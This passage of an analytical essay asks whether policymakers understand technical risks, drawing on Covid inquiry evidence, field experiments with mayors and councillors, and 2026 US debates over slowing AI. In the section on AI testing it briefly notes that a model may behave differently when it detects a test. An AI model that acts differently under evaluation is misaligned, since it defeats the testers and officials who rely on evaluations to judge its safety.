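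But most of the notes give Vallance's verdict without Johnson's words, so nobody else can judge how well Johnson understood. A tired adviser may also be more likely to write down a bad meeting than a good one. Johnson had been seriously ill with Covid that spring, and Vallance testified that Johnson had trouble concentrating for a short time afterwards. That might help explain the notes from May, but it explains the July note less well, because Vallance saw no obvious change in Johnson once he had been better for a few weeks.

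Some of the apparent confusion Vallance recorded may have been reasonable questioning. On 7 September Johnson asked whether the whole thing was a "mirage" and whether the curves followed a natural pattern whatever the government did. Vallance noted "incredulity in the room". But it is reasonable to ask how much of a fall in infections is due to government measures, and statisticians later argued about that question for the first lockdown.

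Vallance told the inquiry that Johnson would take one position in a meeting and a different one later, and "sometimes was trying to test people's positions", as quoted in PoliticsHome's *Boris Johnson Was "Bamboozled" By Scientific Advice During Covid Pandemic*. Vallance did not say that Johnson pretended to misunderstand, but an observer could easily mistake a deliberate challenge for a failure to understand. This can't explain everything in the notes, though. Johnson was probably not testing his advisers when he asked which line on a graph was the dark red one.

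Vallance also said that Johnson was not unique. According to PoliticsHome, he had gathered from foreign advisers that it was "true in every country" that leaders did not always fully grasp scientific concepts. Kirby and colleagues report him saying only that advisers elsewhere in Europe had suggested at least one other leader had struggled. In both versions he was relaying what other advisers had told him, so this is weak evidence about any particular leader.

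### What the inquiry found about other ministers

Helen MacNamara, then the deputy cabinet secretary, told the inquiry that many ministers lacked confidence that they could understand technical material. Hallett accepted that ministers and civil servants without scientific training often found such material hard to understand and question. But MacNamara was describing confidence, which is also only a proxy for understanding, since a confident minister may misread a graph without seeking the help that a less confident one may ask for.

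Hallett's most specific finding is that ministers did not understand the difference between a forecast and a scenario. A forecast estimates what will happen, such as the number of cases next week, while a scenario describes what would happen under certain assumptions, such as no new restrictions. In autumn 2020 the government publicly used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown. When events turned out differently, some politicians and newspapers attacked the modellers for getting their "predictions" wrong.

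This evidence is stronger than a private note because anyone can compare what the modellers wrote with how the government used it. Still, a minister might have understood the difference and used the frightening figures because they were persuasive. The advisers may share some of the blame, since one modeller, Matthew Keeling, told the inquiry that his colleagues often struggled to explain uncertainties clearly. Hallett recommended preparing a short training module on scientific concepts and models for ministers and officials to take at the start of the next emergency.

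Officials can also understand more than their public statements suggest. Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. But Johnson told the inquiry that he had seen the slogan's limits since 28 February, after a conversation with the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty. If his recollection is right, someone who judged him by his government's slogan would have underestimated his understanding.

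### Fluent words and honest disagreement

Observers who rely on proxies tend to mistake fluent vocabulary for understanding, or disagreement for ignorance. zroe1, for example, was impressed that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, had said "We are now entering the era of AI agents". Lieu has a computer science degree and may well understand the risk, but anyone could pick up that sentence from a newspaper. Don Beyer, another Democrat, came closer to an explanation when he was not reassured by people who say "we can always unplug it". He identified a safeguard that people rely on, though he did not explain in the quoted passage why it might fail.

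Lieu also illustrates the second mistake. While he co-chaired a House task force on AI, he was unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced models. He told Politico that before legislating he would have to know which danger a law was supposed to prevent, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. An observer who equated understanding with support for strict rules would have underrated him, because he was asking how the harm would come about, which a legislator needs to know before writing a law.

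zroe1 argued that "those who know the technology fear it", because three of the members most concerned about AI safety had technical backgrounds. But that comparison starts with worried members and looks for training among them. It should also start with the trained members and count how many are worried. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and called licences for advanced models "the wrong path". He isn't among the 21. Politico linked his scepticism partly to months of conversations with IBM and its allies. He may have been too willing to believe them, but that would be a problem of whose advice he trusted, and it wouldn't mean he had failed to understand the other side.

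Often one more question would be enough to avoid both mistakes.

| What the official said or did | Hasty conclusion | Another explanation | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoke of "the era of AI agents" | Understands the risk | Has picked up a current phrase | What can go wrong with an agent that can't go wrong with a chatbot? |
| Signed a statement about extinction | Can explain the danger | Trusts the scientists it cites | What would have to happen first? |
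| Asked if the epidemic curves were a "mirage" | Doesn't understand epidemics | Doubts that the measures caused the fall | What would the figures look like if you were right? |
| Opposed licences for advanced models | Doesn't understand the risk | Thinks licences would not reduce it | What evidence would change your mind? |

Researchers could also test how well these proxies measure understanding. They could interview a few dozen legislators or senior aides in confidence, grade their explanations of AI risk, and compare the grades with those people's speeches, signatures and votes. If legislators who spoke fluently about AI explained the risk no better than those who never mentioned it, scoring more speeches would waste money. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

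## Whether better understanding leads to different decisions

People who brief officials usually assume that an official who understands a danger will act on it. For that to happen, good information has to change what the official believes, and the new belief has to change what the official does. Researchers have tested both steps with politicians and civil servants, but nearly always on routine issues such as taxes and schools.

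### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) describe the most direct test in *How Research Affects Policy*. In late 2016 they worked with a national association of municipalities at its convention for mayors about to start a new term. They invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the trial, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on collecting more local tax. An instructor presented studies in which a reminder letter got more people to pay on time, answered questions and handed out a printed summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

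Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls. About 32% of the towns in the uninvited group were sending reminders. Among mayors who chose to attend, the session raised the probability of sending them by about 10 percentage points (standard error 5.3), so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 21 points. Averaged over all invited mayors, the effect was about 4 points (0.38 × 10.3).

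The session also changed beliefs. The instructor had given 12% as the main estimate of how much the letters increased tax payments. When interviewers later asked what the letters would achieve locally, answers in the uninvited towns differed from that figure by about 7 percentage points on average. Attending the session reduced this error by about a fifth. Town tax officials' estimates also improved, although the session was for mayors, so someone had apparently passed the information on.

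The trial can't show whether the mayors acted because they understood the research. Some may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, and Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation alone might have worked just as well. The researchers also chose a policy that was cheap, uncontroversial, within a mayor's power and likely to bring in money. Few warnings about catastrophic technology lead to a proposal with any of those advantages.

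### Evidence that politicians don't want to believe

Mayors had little reason to resist reminder letters, but Danish political scientists studied what happens when evidence contradicts a politician's views. In November 2014 they emailed all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors, and 954 responded. The councillors first said whether they thought public or private organisations should provide public services, a long-running dispute in Danish politics. Some then saw invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and had to pick the one that did better. Working out the percentages gave a clear answer, with 84% for one school and 75% for the other.

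When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors chose correctly, whatever they thought of private schools. When the labels were "public" and "private", opinions made a large difference. Across this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, 84% to 98% of councillors got the answer right if it strongly suited their views. Only 38% to 61% did so if it strongly contradicted them. (These ranges are statistical estimates for people at the extremes of opinion, and one of the four comparisons could have been chance.)

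A third experiment tested whether more evidence would help. Councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures about rehabilitation centres, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between its natural supporters and opponents grew from 28 points with one set to 50 with five, mainly because the supporters got better at finding the correct answer, which was the one they liked. The gap also grew when the public provider did better, but not by a statistically significant amount. Giving ministers more evidence may therefore mostly help those who already agree with it.

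The figures were invented and the councillors lost nothing by getting them wrong, so they may be more careful with real decisions, which they have to answer for. But Christensen and Moynihan (2024) found that politicians who had to justify their judgements relied more on their existing attitudes and less on the information in front of them. This is another reason to use an explain-back to ask the minister how the harm would happen, not why they hold a position.

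### How officials weigh new results

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured how much people change their beliefs in response to new evidence. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers and aid staff. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme such as cash payments to families, then did so again after seeing new results.

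The policymakers initially expected more from the programmes than the researchers did, and were more certain, despite knowing less about them. Participants in general changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news and paid too little attention to how precise a result was. Vivalt and Coville calculated that, with these biases, a typical participant who had seen six studies would expect a programme to raise school enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, when correct reasoning would give 4.1. The participant would also be too certain, with a likely range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

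These estimates are noisy. Only 55% of the measured changes in belief fell within the range expected from sensibly combining old beliefs with new evidence. In a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news, and about a quarter of the officials did not change their estimates. But the officials gave too little weight to study size. In one comparison, they gave a study with 38 times as many participants only about five times the weight.

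Precision matters when an official reads the results of a test of an AI model. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten simulated attacks, which left a range of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. If it had succeeded in 300 of 1,000, the success rate in the test would still have been 30%, but the range would have been about 27% to 33%. Participants in Vivalt and Coville's research paid more attention to precision when they saw the sample size instead of a statistical range, so an adviser should probably say "three out of ten".

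### From routine policy to risks without precedent

There is good reason to expect briefings on catastrophic risks to have less effect than the session in Brazil. The mayors heard about an intervention that researchers had tested repeatedly, and they could stop sending letters if nothing happened. Researchers can't run similar trials of ways to prevent human extinction. A government that restricts advanced AI gives up some of the benefits immediately and, if the restrictions work, may never be able to show what they prevented.

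Catastrophic risks can also call for a different response to uncertainty than other policy problems do. Vivalt and Coville asked participants to divide real money between cash payments, school meals and further research. When the results for cash payments were less precise, participants gave research 5.7 percentage points more of the money. Funding more research is sensible for a program like school meals, but when a danger may leave no time to act, the need for more research can become a reason to wait, which is half of the evidence dilemma.

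Experts may have a better chance of a fair hearing on new risks, before parties adopt positions on them. Danish councillors read the figures fairly well when the labels gave them no side to take. Parties have argued about private schools for decades but are only starting to form positions on loss of control of AI. No published experiment appears to have tested whether officials give experts a fairer hearing on a catastrophic technology risk before their party adopts a position.

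### What stands between understanding and action

Officials who agree about a danger may still disagree about what government should do. When Hatz and colleagues surveyed local US officials in 2022 and 2023, Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI, but Democrats consistently supported regulation more. More information about those effects would probably do little to narrow this gap in support.

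Many officials also lack power. In the same survey, 57% thought they were unlikely to make any decision about AI in the next few years. Congress has power but is divided. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that when the House returned on 14 September 2026, it had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign. Responsibility for AI was also spread across committees that rarely act together.

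Those who wanted action disagreed about what it should be. Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, while some Democrats preferred tougher safety reviews or mandatory reporting. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI supported Senate committee talks that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry regulate itself.

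An official who sees no workable option may give up. García Martínez met British parliamentarians who pointed out that governments had not even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet, and asked how they could manage something as powerful as AI. People who reason like this may understand the danger well. A credible proposal would help them more than another explanation of the risk.

### Trump's refusal to slow down

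On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The next day a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down. He said the United States was leading China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was needed and argued that winning would itself help with the risks.

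An official could understand every warning about AI and still decide against slowing it down. Suppose two officials both believe that AI has a 10% chance of escaping human control at the present pace, and that a slowdown would reduce this to 5% but raise the chance of China taking the lead from 20% to 40%. The slowdown removes 5 percentage points of one risk and adds 20 of the other, so it is worthwhile only if loss of control would be more than four times as bad as a Chinese lead. If the first official thinks it would be ten times as bad and the second thinks it would be twice as bad, the first will support the slowdown and the second will oppose it, though neither has misunderstood the risks. But someone who expects loss of control to mean extinction would probably put the ratio far above four, so an adviser should ask the second official what they think loss of control would lead to.

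Trump's reasons included factual claims as well as priorities. He told reporters that the warnings were about "things that won't happen". In a telephone call the next day, he insisted that robots would not take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. It is unclear from his remarks which kind of reason mattered more to him, or whether he had followed the argument that people could lose control of AI before dismissing it.

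An interviewer could learn more by asking the policymaker what he would do if the warnings were right. If he would still refuse to slow down, his priorities are enough to explain the refusal. If he would slow down, the disagreement is about the facts, and the interviewer can ask which step in the argument he doubts.

The position of Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, was closer to a pure disagreement about priorities. He accepted the need for "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but warned that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the AI race to China.

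David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's science council, wrote to Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He added that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should slow down without waiting for anyone's permission. He was right that outsiders can't see what the companies see. But his advice did not address one of the companies' main reasons for wanting government help, which is that a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals. He may have considered that reason a pretext, since he also accused the executives of worrying about lawsuits. Testing whether he understood how AI could escape control would not settle the dispute, which is about the companies' incentives.

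### When trusting a process is enough

Officials can also act well without understanding the science. According to Patrick Vallance's notes, Boris Johnson struggled with doubling times in July 2020, yet his government's vaccine programme that year was a success. A taskforce led by Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, secured six vaccines of four types before anyone knew which would work. The medicines regulator then examined the trial data, and Britain began vaccinating people in December. Johnson needed to understand that buying several types would protect the country if some failed, but not how each vaccine worked. Some of the vaccines did arrive late or not at all.

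It was reasonable to trust this process. The regulator had decades of experience with vaccines, large trials to examine, and nothing to sell. The taskforce had a clear goal. If a vaccine turned out to have a serious side effect, doctors would report cases and the government could stop using it.

President Ford's 1976 decision on swine flu shows how trust in a process can fail. The procedure looked sound, but officials had treated making the vaccine and using it as one decision, and Ford did not notice. British ministers later trusted pandemic plans that were designed mainly for influenza. Officials who rely on a process still need to know which danger it was designed for.

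The official also needs to know how fast the danger can grow. If infections double every three days, they increase about fivefold in a week (2^(7/3) ≈ 5). Even an excellent committee may leave a minister acting on badly outdated figures if it reports only weekly. Someone who doesn't understand doubling has no reason to ask for daily reports.

Processes for judging advanced AI have no comparable record. No regulator has approved or rejected enough models for anyone to count its mistakes. Testers often need the companies' permission, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Officials without technical training can still ask who chose the testers, who pays them, whether critics have seen the results and what finding would make the testers recommend a halt. Good answers are evidence that the process is honest, but an honest tester can miss a danger. An official who relies on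 AI testing should therefore understand at least why a model could pass a test and still be dangerous.

Even a reliable process can't determine how much risk a country should accept or how much it should give up to reduce that risk. Officials who ask experts to make that choice are using them to avoid blame for it.

### Attempts to raise understanding

Officials' judgement has improved in several trials, though usually on tasks unlike those a catastrophe would pose. Vivalt and Coville cite earlier work in which group discussion, summaries that combine many studies, decision aids and training in econometrics (the statistical study of cause and effect) all had some success. In the econometrics trial, Sultan Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned senior Pakistani civil servants to the training, and those who took it placed more value on evidence from experiments and were more willing to act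 on it.

The benefits of a short course can last. Welton Chang and colleagues gave some volunteers in a forecasting tournament less than an hour of training in probability and common errors of judgement. The trained volunteers' forecasts of world events were about 6% to 11% more accurate than those of untrained volunteers, and the advantage lasted through a tournament year. But the volunteers made many forecasts and learned how accurate they had been, which ministers seldom do.

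Scientists who work in legislators' offices can explain issues repeatedly, but there is little evidence about their effect. The closest trial tested a looser arrangement, in which Max Crowley, Taylor Scott and colleagues put researchers on child and family policy in touch with randomly chosen congressional offices. Members in those offices later introduced more bills that mentioned research. Such a mention is only a proxy for a member's understanding, since an aide or the researcher may have supplied it.

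Better graphs can prevent particular mistakes, as when Harman and colleagues added active cases to a graph of new infections. But policymakers can still forget the explanation, as Johnson sometimes did after following one in a meeting. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians may find a dense argument persuasive at the time but soon forget it, and she prefers short lines that they can repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built". That line is memorable but covers only the first step in the argument for loss of control. Advisers could check how much of the rest policymakers remembered by asking them about a new case a month later.

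Two studies from 2026 dealt with technology risks, but both tested members of the public rather than policymakers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a Harvard talk and two-sided conversation. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. The rise shows that the event was persuasive, but people can raise an estimate without being able to explain the danger any better.

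In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies. One experiment covered science funding (1,007 people) and another covered satellite cybersecurity (894 people). Compared with reading an expert's account, writing a story made both subjects feel closer by almost the same amount, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). But attitudes to policy shifted by 0.16 standard deviations on science funding and 0.54 on satellites. Making a risk feel close therefore does not have a predictable effect on policy views. The method could also make an unlikely disaster feel as close as a likely one, so an official would still need to know the odds.

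A trial with officials would be possible but would need many of them. If a briefing raised the share of legislators who took some step against a risk, such as sponsoring an amendment, from 30% to 40%, researchers would need about 350 legislators with the briefing and 350 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total of 700 is more than the 650 members of the House of Commons, so researchers would have to recruit from several parliaments or include aides and local officials. They would also have to test comprehension before and after the briefing, because a change in behaviour alone would not show that understanding had caused it.
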